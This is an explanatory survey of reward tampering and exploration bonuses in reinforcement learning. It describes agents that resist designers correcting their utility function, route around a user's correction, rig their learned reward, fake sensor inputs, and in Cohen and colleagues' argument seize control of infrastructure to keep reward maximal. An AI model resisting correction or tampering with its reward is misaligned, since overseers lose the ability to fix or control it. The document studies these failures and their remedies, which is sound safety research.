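Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the function that returns 1 is optimal. The ignorant agent gives the same value to every self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent may rewrite itself, but every policy it adopts is still optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. This guarantee offers little protection, because it also holds for the ignorant agent.

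The realistic agent has to judge the future by its present function and also foresee the effects of a change. Without that foresight, it would be the ignorant agent. A hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later moves still types the command, because it doesn't judge them by its present function. When an agent has both features, the designer doesn't have to penalize self-modification, and the agent can still make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

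This kind of safety is measured by the original utility function. If that function contains a mistake, the realistic agent will resist designers who try to fix it. If the designers meant the function to improve through learning, the agent has reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report false wins, because that would leave its utility function unchanged while giving the function false information.

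### A reward function that the agent can reach

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, first released in 2019, treats the reward function as one more part of the world that can change. They write the reward at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state and Θ_t (theta) is a "reward parameter", a setting that determines which states earn reward. The designer's intended reward has the same form with a fixed parameter Θ*. The next value of Θ depends on its present value, on Θ*, on the state and on the agent's action, which allows for corrections by a user as well as interference by the agent.

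They analyse the model with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it tries to raise, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means that the first item may affect the second. An agent can have reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In the diagram for a standard agent, the designer wants the agent to earn reward through the chain that runs from an action through the next state to the reward. Tampering follows another chain, from the action through Θ to the reward.

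Such a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. A missing arrow means that one thing has no direct effect on another. If no chain of arrows connects an action to the reward through Θ, then changing Θ can't raise the reward, however capable the agent is. An arrow that is present means only that an effect is possible. The diagram would have the same arrows even if the button were disconnected or the reward were already at its maximum in every state. The proof of safety also depends on the assumption behind each missing arrow being correct.

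The remedy, current-reward planning, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. With m as the last time step, the two agents choose their action at time k to maximize different sums:

| Agent | What it maximizes at time k |
|---|---|
| Standard | R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m) |
| Current-reward planner | R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k) |

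The standard agent can raise its total reward by changing the later values of Θ. The planner uses Θ_k throughout, and that value was set before it acted. PGRD's planner also keeps its reward fixed while it looks ahead.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. There are two reward parameters, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and each is either +1 or −1. On every step the agent's reward is

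Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, but the starting function is wrong and has −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both parameters. The agent can also step on a parameter's own square to flip its sign. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, so the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things is:

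| In the goal area | Starting function | Corrected function | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Two rocks only | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Diamond and two rocks | +1 | −1 | +3 |

Given enough time, the standard agent flips the diamond parameter and brings in everything, earning a reward of 3 per step. Under the corrected reward function, which is the user's standard, this is worth −1.

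A current-reward planner that foresees how a changed reward function would change its later behaviour compares the outcomes using the starting function. If it leaves the function alone, it will bring in both rocks, for +2. If it flips the diamond parameter, it will later bring in all three objects, for only +1. If it visits the user, it will later bring in the diamond alone, for −1. It therefore leaves the parameters alone, walks around the user and collects the rocks. This outcome is worth −2 to the user, which is worse than what the tampering agent achieves. Avoiding a correction is also a form of tampering, so this planner still tampers even though it leaves the parameters alone.

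Other current-reward planners plan as if their present reward function will determine all their later actions, ignoring the effect of any change to it. Such an agent has no reason to visit the parameter squares or to avoid the user, whose square lies on its direct route to the objects. It walks through that square, receives the correction and then collects the diamond. This good result depends partly on the layout, because an indifferent agent wouldn't go out of its way for a correction. If the user had been in a far corner, it would have collected the rocks.

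The choice between the two planners matters less when the starting reward function is correct. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a version in which the agent starts with a reward for diamonds, but rocks are more plentiful and the agent can push a word block to make rocks valuable instead. The standard agent pushes the block, while the current-reward planner pursues the diamonds.

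### What each remedy costs

A designer who uses current-reward planning has to choose whether the agent will resist changes to its reward function or be indifferent to them. An agent that foresees the effects of such changes will protect its reward function from accidents, but also from correction by its designers. An indifferent agent accepts corrections and is simpler to build, but it won't try to preserve a good reward function. According to Everitt and colleagues, some variants of SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, may already protect the reward function, while Q-learning itself may be indifferent to changes in it.

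Both planners must be able to calculate what reward their current function would give in an imagined state. Everitt and colleagues think designers could fairly easily convert most agents that plan with a model to this kind of planning, but that agents without a model may be harder to convert.

The guarantees also require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, an agent might rewrite its reward to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not the value of Θ itself. For an agent that foresees the effects of changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn from the user's reaction.

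Current-reward planning does not protect the information that the reward function reads. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. If the agent and its reward function share sensors, false data also deprives the agent of information it needs, which discourages this kind of tampering to some extent. Separate sensors would remove that deterrent.

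One remedy for input tampering is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. In a version of the grid where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, such a function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. A suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could write down that policy wouldn't need reinforcement learning. A practical function has to recognize success without prescribing every step. History-based reward also can't prevent reward-function tampering, because the original function can't penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it.

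Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture over its camera still has correct beliefs about where the real diamond is, so it gains nothing. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that represents 90 per cent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent can again either resist further training or be indifferent to its effects. Also, no reward function can recover the state of the task from the agent's beliefs if its observations never reveal that state.

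### Learning a reward without steering it

An agent could also treat its reward function as unknown and try to learn it. In Everitt and Hutter's "value reinforcement learning", for example, the agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a hidden utility function. The agent's beliefs define a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to wirehead, without a list of forbidden actions. An agent of this general type would visit the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid as soon as possible, because the visit gives it information about its reward function.

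But an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may prefer to learn a goal that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. They describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function after each complete history. The process is "riggable" if the agent's policy can change the reward function it will learn on average. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent only gathers evidence about them. The probability of a reward function R after a history h is then

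P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ (mu). The agent's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but not the link between μ and R.

Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. In the version for a learning agent, money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and every move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is the average of the banker and doctor rewards.

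Suppose the agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks the father and then fetches the stethoscope, it makes three moves and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it takes the money without asking anyone, it earns 4.9 by its own estimate (half of 10, minus 0.1). So it avoids asking, although it knows what the answer would be. Under the doctor reward, which is the correct one, taking the money earns −0.1, whereas walking straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in this grid, and the agents learned to avoid asking.

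If the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward by choosing whom to ask. In a version where the only decision is which parent to ask, the banker reward gives 10 points and the doctor reward gives 1. If asking the mother loses a point under either reward, the agent still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though both reward functions rank that choice below asking the father. The researchers prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that no process immune to rigging can.

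Preventing rigging isn't enough, because the agent can still influence which reward it learns. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent can't raise the chance of hearing "banker". But when the parents disagree, its choice of whom to ask decides what it learns. In the grid, it asks the father because he is closer, and it expects to earn 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, it actually averages 2.45. *Rigged reward learning*, an online post on the same problem, gives a similar example of a household robot. The robot expects its owner to arrive in an hour and choose between tidying and cooking with equal odds. By setting its own switch at random now, with the same odds, it gains an extra hour of work on a goal that nobody chose.

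The learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is sure that the parents agree but doesn't know what they agree on. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. In their example, an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if the designer had never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing one, since that doesn't change what would have happened.

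Everitt and colleagues point out that agents of this kind can still have reason to get information by harmful means, such as interrogating the user by force. An agent that learns directly from the user's feedback also needs an assumption about how the feedback relates to what the user wants. It can't check this assumption against data because it never observes the intended reward, and it may dismiss a genuine correction if the assumption is wrong. An agent that estimates what would have happened without its influence may ignore a correction that the user makes only because of something the agent did. Both calculations can require a lot of computation.

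Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designer therefore has to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its reward in an uninfluenceable way but is indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch off the learning process and leave the agent with its current reward function.

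### Whether the agent can tell the message from its meaning

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that rewards are ambiguous even when perfectly accurate. Cohen explains the setting in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward.

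The reward might depend on how good the world is or on the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far. Putting a card marked "1" in front of the camera would distinguish them, and the agent would receive a reward of 1, as the camera hypothesis predicts. Because the agent only ever receives the signal, no observation can count against the hypothesis that the reward depends on the signal.

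A hypothetical example shows why the agent might try the card. Suppose it receives 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card adds 0.4 to every step, or 400 in total. If it is false, the agent loses at most one step's reward, 0.6, by trying. The card is therefore worth trying if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15 per cent. With only one step left, the probability would have to exceed 60 per cent.

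The argument needs several assumptions, and a designer could try to make any of them false:

- The agent plans far ahead in an environment that it has to learn about.
- It is capable enough to think of the camera hypothesis.
- It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the intended hypothesis.
- It recognizes when an experiment is worth making, and this experiment costs little under either hypothesis.
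- Its actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it control of the reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this fails for an AI with a restricted set of actions, but that access to the internet could allow many complex ones.
- It can defeat people who try to stop it, much as a Go program defeats human players.

The last two assumptions make the agent's strange behavior dangerous. Once the reward is at its maximum, the agent can gain only by making sure that it stays there, as was also true of Ring and Orseau's survival agent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, suggests that lasting control of the reward could require control of all existing infrastructure. In an article published by The Decoder, the three researchers conclude that a sufficiently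 advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The restriction to such agents matters because the argument relies heavily on the capabilities in the list.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, and risk-averse agents, and they raise concerns about each. The 2020 paper describes a pessimistic agent, which scores each action by the least favourable hypothesis that it still finds plausible. The card achieves nothing under the intended hypothesis, so the agent gives the experiment a low score and doesn't run it. This protection lasts only as long as the agent still finds the intended hypothesis plausible.

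### Whether trained agents aim at reward

All these arguments assume an agent that calculates which actions will bring it the most reward or utility. The online forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* discusses Alex Turner's argument that training by reward need not produce such an agent. Steven Byrnes has made a related complaint that even experts talk loosely as if reinforcement-learning agents made plans to maximize future reward.

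Turner's main examples are policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In the simplest method of this family, the policy's parameters θ change after an action a in state s by

α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, G is the return that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward affects only how far the parameters move, and the policy needn't represent it at all. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processing led to that result, and this probably concerned rubbish and bins, not the button.

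One answer is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Turner also expects that a robot that cares about tidiness and understands the button would not press it, because the robot would foresee that doing so would train it to press more and tidy less. Such a robot reasons like the realistic agent in the 2016 theorems, with tidiness as its present utility function.

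The main reply to this objection, from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that plans by predicting its reward signal, as AIXI does, is designed to pursue reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI but doubts that real systems resemble it. The distinction between agents designed to plan for reward and other agents is also blurry, because a method like PPO might produce a network that has learned to plan for reward.

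Another part of the objection is weaker for language models. Turner originally reasoned that an agent would develop other aims before it had any concept of reward. But a language model learns about reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-directed processing from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't make it a model's main aim.

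An agent can also learn to tamper without aiming at reward. If a policy-gradient agent in the corridor happens to press the button early in training and receives 10, the update makes pressing more likely, regardless of what the agent represents. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. That still depends on controlling access, which Everitt and colleagues hoped to make unnecessary. The disagreement is about an agent that learned its habits from ordinary work, has never pressed the button and knows exactly what the button does. Theory alone doesn't settle what that agent will do, because that depends on what training has led it to value.

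## The view that an exploration bonus should leave the task unchanged

The novelty bonus in the corridor helped because it led the agent to the food. Many designers want a bonus only to help the agent find a rare reward sooner, and they want the agent to behave afterward as if the bonus had never existed.

Rare rewards are a problem because an agent learns little from a reward of zero. Many problems give a non-zero reward only after a long sequence of actions, as Barto (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update is proportional to the return, so an agent doesn't change its policy until it first reaches the reward. Suppose the corridor is 20 steps long and any step to the left sends the agent back to the start. An agent that moves at random must step right 20 times in a row to reach the reward, which takes about 2.1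 million steps on average. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, long a standard test of exploration, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under the best play, with deadly obstacles in between (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*).

An exploration bonus fills the gaps. The agent learns from

r = e + β × i

where e is the task reward, i is the bonus and β (beta) sets its weight. Barto counts a bonus that Richard Sutton proposed in 1991 among the early examples. The main families of bonus differ in how they compute i.

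### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. Researchers have used both 1/√N(s) and 1/N(s), which fade at very different speeds:

| Visit to the same state | 1/√N | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 4th | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25th | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100th | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000th | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total over 10,000 visits | 198.5 | 9.8 |

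Counting works in a small grid but fails when states seldom repeat. Two screens of a video game that differ in one pixel are different states, so almost every screen has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They train a density model, which gives every screen a probability. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were a plain table holding N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ sightings in total, then ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations for N̂ gives

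N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a model simple enough to check by hand. It has four possible observations and starts each one with a count of 1. If the agent has made six observations and two of them were "red", the model gives red a probability of 3/10, which rises to 4/11 after another red. The formula then gives a pseudo-count of exactly 3 and a bonus of 1/√3, or 0.58. Pseudo-counts have an advantage over a table when the model generalizes, because a screen the agent has never seen gets a positive pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones, and so earns a smaller bonus.

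The formula gives a small bonus when seeing a screen again barely changes the model, because ρ′ is then close to ρ and the pseudo-count is large. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that counting visits is closely related to rewarding an agent for what it learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks, and by 2018 the best methods of this kind had found about half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

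### Rewarding surprise

A second family of bonuses pays the agent for making mistakes in its predictions. The agent trains a network f to predict the next observation from the present one and the action, and the bonus is the squared error:

i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the observation, x′ is the next observation, and φ (phi) is a network that reduces an image to a short list of features, because predicting raw pixels works badly. The error is usually high where the agent has little experience and falls as the agent gains more.

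In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score or a signal that a game had ended. With features trained to identify which action the agent took, they still outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros. they discovered 11 levels. When two of these agents played Pong against each other, their rallies became so long that the emulator broke down.

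The agents did well partly because dying earned them little curiosity reward, since it returned them to an opening screen they had seen many times and could predict. The researchers also credit the games' designers, since good ones place new sights along the route to success. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent scored below a random one. The high scores are therefore evidence about how people design games as much as about curiosity.

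Random network distillation, the method of the other 2018 paper, changes what the agent predicts. A "target" network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A "predictor" network f̂ learns to produce the same numbers, and the bonus is its squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The predictor can match the target only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates novelty.

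Burda and colleagues combined this bonus with the game score in Montezuma's Revenge. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. They believed their method was the first to beat the average human score in the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Training took about two billion frames.

They also let the bonus continue into the next game after the agent dies. If future bonuses stopped at death, a curious agent would avoid any risky jump, even one that might lead to a secret room. The score does have to stop at death, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again. PPO, the algorithm they trained with, normally estimates one total for future reward, so they added a second estimate and kept the bonus and the score separate.

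The bonus still changed how the agents played. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) cites a habit that Burda and colleagues named "dancing with skulls", in which the agents lingered beside dangerous enemies. Such moments are rare, so they keep earning the bonus, but they don't raise the score.

### The noisy television

Learning cannot make a truly random event predictable, so a bonus for prediction error never fades. Take a fair coin whose sides count as 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. If the bonus is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome, its average for a perfectly modelled event is the event's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A television that jumps at random among 16 channels would then give an average bonus of 4 bits per press of the remote control.

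Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in their games, so they tested for it in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

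Learning slowed drastically, which the paper shows with learning curves rather than a single number. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television.

A designer can avoid the problem by paying for improvement instead of error. Learning progress compares the model before and after it trains on an observation:

i = (error of the old model) − (error of the new model)

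If practice cuts the agent's prediction error on a stiff door from 0.5 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.2. Its error on the coin stays at 0.25, so tossing it earns nothing. Burda and colleagues object that such measures take a lot of computation and are hard to use at scale.

Information gain rests on the same idea. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible facts about the world, and the bonus measures how far an observation shifts it:

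i = Σ p(z | o) × log [ p(z | o) / p(z) ]

The sum runs over the possible facts z, and o is the new observation. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this should resist noise. The total unpredictability of an observation is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew z, plus the information the observation carries about z. The images on a noisy television have a lot of this randomness and carry almost no information about z.

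But the result depends on what z stands for. In Belikov's example, the agent throws a fair die, and z is the side that lands face up. Each throw gives the agent log 6, or about 1.79 nats, of new information, and it can keep throwing forever. If z were the die's weighting instead, the bonus would fade as the agent became sure that the die was fair.

| Bonus | Response to a random television |
|---|---|
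| Visit count | Fades if the same pictures recur, but persists if every picture is new |
| Prediction error | Never fades |
| Random network distillation | Should fade, because the target is not random |
| Learning progress | Close to zero once the model stops improving |
| Information gain | Fades for lasting facts, but not for outcomes that keep changing |

Belikov also recommends a less demanding defence, which is to compute the bonus from features that describe only what the agent can control. This does not always work. Burda and colleagues tested two kinds of features in the maze, including this one, and the television slowed both agents. The agent's own action changed the channel, so the channel counted as something it could control.

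### Collecting the bonus without learning about the world

Viteri and colleagues ask what an agent would learn if it maximized an intrinsic reward perfectly, so that a bad result couldn't be blamed on failed training. Their example is a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between "Inspect" and "Play". If it chooses "Inspect", it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays dark. If it chooses "Play", the display keeps working and shows partly random digits and colours each time the agent presses a button. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, and it can hear the alarm whichever option it chooses.

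Inspecting is better than playing because an agent that has inspected knows the rule, and can use it to simulate display outputs with the same statistics as everything a playing agent would have seen. An agent that plays instead can't reproduce the answer that inspecting would have given. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still be about to ring, so in the worst case the agent can do no better than guess.

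An agent that perfectly maximizes a pseudo-count bonus nevertheless plays if its reward covers at least 64 steps, because a live display shows a greater variety of observations. Two rewards for unpredictable observations also lead an agent to play at every discount factor below 1. So does empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it will observe, because only a live display responds to the buttons.

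Information gain leads the agent to inspect at every discount factor below 1. Without discounting, it favors neither choice, because the agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm and listening forever removes both on average, whether or not it inspected.

How a designer measures a change in belief also matters, because some measures give the agent a larger bonus for learning less. Suppose the world has four unknown bits, making 16 equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the bonus is information gain, the first action yields 4 bits and the second yields a total of 3. If the bonus is instead the sum of the absolute changes in all 16 probabilities, the first action yields 1.875, while the second yields 1 at each of its three steps, for a total of 3.

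These results concern permanent choices in worlds built to expose the failure, and exploration rewards used without a task reward. Viteri and colleagues also prove that undiscounted information gain always ranks a more informative policy above a less informative one if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a prior probability above zero. They construct a score that does so for any set of worlds, but no general method can compute it. A designer who can't be sure that a bonus rewards useful exploration has a reason to limit how much the bonus can interfere with the task.

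### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

An ordinary exploration bonus can lead an agent to abandon the task. In the earlier five-cell corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can this time plan without limit. To get it moving, the designer pays a bonus of 1 whenever it enters cell 1. Pacing between cells 0 and 1 earns this bonus on every second step, for a discounted total of 5.26. Repeatedly walking to the food and starting again earns only 5.03, including the bonus on each trip, so the best policy is to keep pacing and never reach the food.

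Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number to each state, and pays the agent for the discounted change in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that, for any task reward and any bounded potential, adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the bonus along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

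[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Because γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and the order of the policies stays the same. This holds from every starting state, so the best policy from each state is also the same. ∎

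If a task can end, the potential of every final state must be zero. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and the agent could increase its total reward by choosing where and when to finish. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus on transitions without this form changes the best policy for some environment and task reward.

In the corridor, the designer can set Φ to 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in cell 1 and to zero elsewhere. Entering cell 1 still gives a reward of 1, but leaving it now gives −1.11, which is worth exactly −1 when discounted by one step. Pacing then gives a total of zero, and walking to the food gives 2.12, the same as without the bonus.

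A planner with a limited depth can still benefit from shaping. Suppose the potential rises by 0.1 per cell towards the food, which requires whoever sets it to know which way the food lies. From cell 0, an agent that looks two steps ahead scores "right, right" at 0.9² × 0.2 = 0.162, and a wasted step followed by "right" at half of that. It walks straight to the food because the sum stops at the last state it simulates, leaving that state's potential in the score. Shaping therefore works here like an estimate of future reward at the end of the plan.

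The theorem implies that a fixed potential would have left the best plan of Sorg's hidden-worm agent unchanged, so the agent would have kept returning to the spot it had emptied. The recency bonus helped because it changed which plan the agent considered best. Invariance suits an agent that will eventually find the right policy by itself and only needs to find it faster.

It also preserves bad solutions. If pressing the corridor's button forever is the agent's best policy, it remains the best policy under every potential.

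### Corrections for bonuses that depend on history

A bonus based on visit counts isn't a function of the state alone, since it shrinks each time the agent returns to the same cell. The 1999 theorem therefore doesn't cover most exploration bonuses. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends potential-based shaping to bonuses that depend on more than the current state, and derives a sufficient condition for preserving the optimal policies. A follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), offers ways to convert most existing bonuses into a form that preserves those policies. It reports that these methods prevented reward hacking and sometimes sped up training.

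One of these conversions, generalized reward matching, pairs each bonus with later deductions that have the same discounted value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single deduction made ten steps after a bonus of 1 must be 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.11. An agent that sees the whole sequence gains nothing from collecting the bonus. A learner can still benefit, because the bonus and the deduction fall on different steps and so encourage different actions during learning.

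Other researchers limit the bonus without matching it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe a method by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training. An agent with a hard task may then lose the bonus while still needing it. In *Redeeming intrinsic rewards via constrained optimization* (2022), Chen and colleagues instead adjust the weight of the bonus automatically, raising it when the agent needs to explore and lowering it when it doesn't. The constraint in the title is that the agent should earn as much task reward as it could without a bonus. The algorithm therefore needs a running estimate of that amount, and the estimate is poor early in training, when the agent has found little reward. Huang and Ontañón train separate policies for the task reward and the shaped reward, which keeps the bonus out of the task policy's objective but rules out some learning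 algorithms.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested reward matching in five maps of MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the seven-by-seven area in front of it. They trained PPO agents with no bonus, a visit-count bonus, a curiosity bonus for prediction error, and an entropy bonus for keeping the policy random. They tested each bonus with and without matching, and ran each combination ten times. Four of the maps are easy enough for at least some agents to learn without a bonus, so the researchers could compare behaviour as well as scores.

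| Map | No bonus | Plain bonus | Bonus with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small locked room | 8 of 10 runs learn | Count learns fastest, then curiosity; entropy learns in 8 of 10 | Reaches the top score later than the plain bonus |
| Empty room | Learns | Slightly faster, except curiosity | As good as the plain bonus or better |
| Four rooms | Learns | Lower scores with all three | Lower scores, except with entropy |
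| Two doors to open in order | 8 of 10 | Count and curiosity 10 of 10; entropy settles on a poor policy | Curiosity 10 of 10; count and entropy 7 of 10 |
| Large locked room | None | Count 4 of 10; the others none | Count 6 of 10; the others none |

In the large locked room, where the agent has to find a key before it can reach the goal, the agent learned with the plain count bonus and failed without it. In the four rooms, agents with a plain entropy or curiosity bonus spent too long searching inside rooms. Matching reduced this for both, but made the count agent worse at finding the goal.

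The researchers also measured how much each trained agent's movements differed from those of the agents without a bonus, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 2 (no overlap). Matching reduced the difference from 0.99 to 0.55 with the entropy bonus in the two-door map, but matching raised it from 0.42 to 0.79 with the count bonus in the empty room. A small difference isn't necessarily good, because the agents without a bonus often hadn't found the best route, and in several maps the agents with a bonus came closer to it.

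Two features of the experiment limit what a designer can learn from it about matching. The researchers tuned the bonus weight separately for each method, using 1 for the plain count bonus and 0.05 for the matched one in the four rooms, so any difference between those agents could come from the weight. Judging by the rollout settings, each run also lasted only about two million steps, compared with 40 million in the study they were following. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, and many of these agents stopped well short of it, so an invariant bonus can still leave an agent with bad habits when training ends.

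Research on these bonuses in 2025 and 2026 has therefore returned to small worlds where the best behaviour is known. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recommend the visit count, the oldest of the three bonuses, for finding a rare reward early. Belikov doubts that any change to an information-based bonus will stop agents from settling on an easy source of the bonus, and proposes changing the environment instead. If every action used up energy and a tired agent lost control of its movements, the agent would have to leave the television to look for food. Belikov suggests this as an experiment, and a designer could use it only where the environment can be changed in this way.

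### Language models and comparisons within a group

Language models that learn to reason face the same shortage of reward. A model may receive 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, and on a hard problem it may make many attempts without a correct answer. Its state is the text written so far, and long texts almost never repeat, so a useful count of visits to each state would need a density model or a coarser unit, such as the final answer.

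A model given a bonus for surprising text could earn it by writing nonsense, which is a version of the noisy television problem. If the model picks tokens (words or pieces of words) uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries at least 15.6 bits of surprise on average, far more than a token in a sensible argument.

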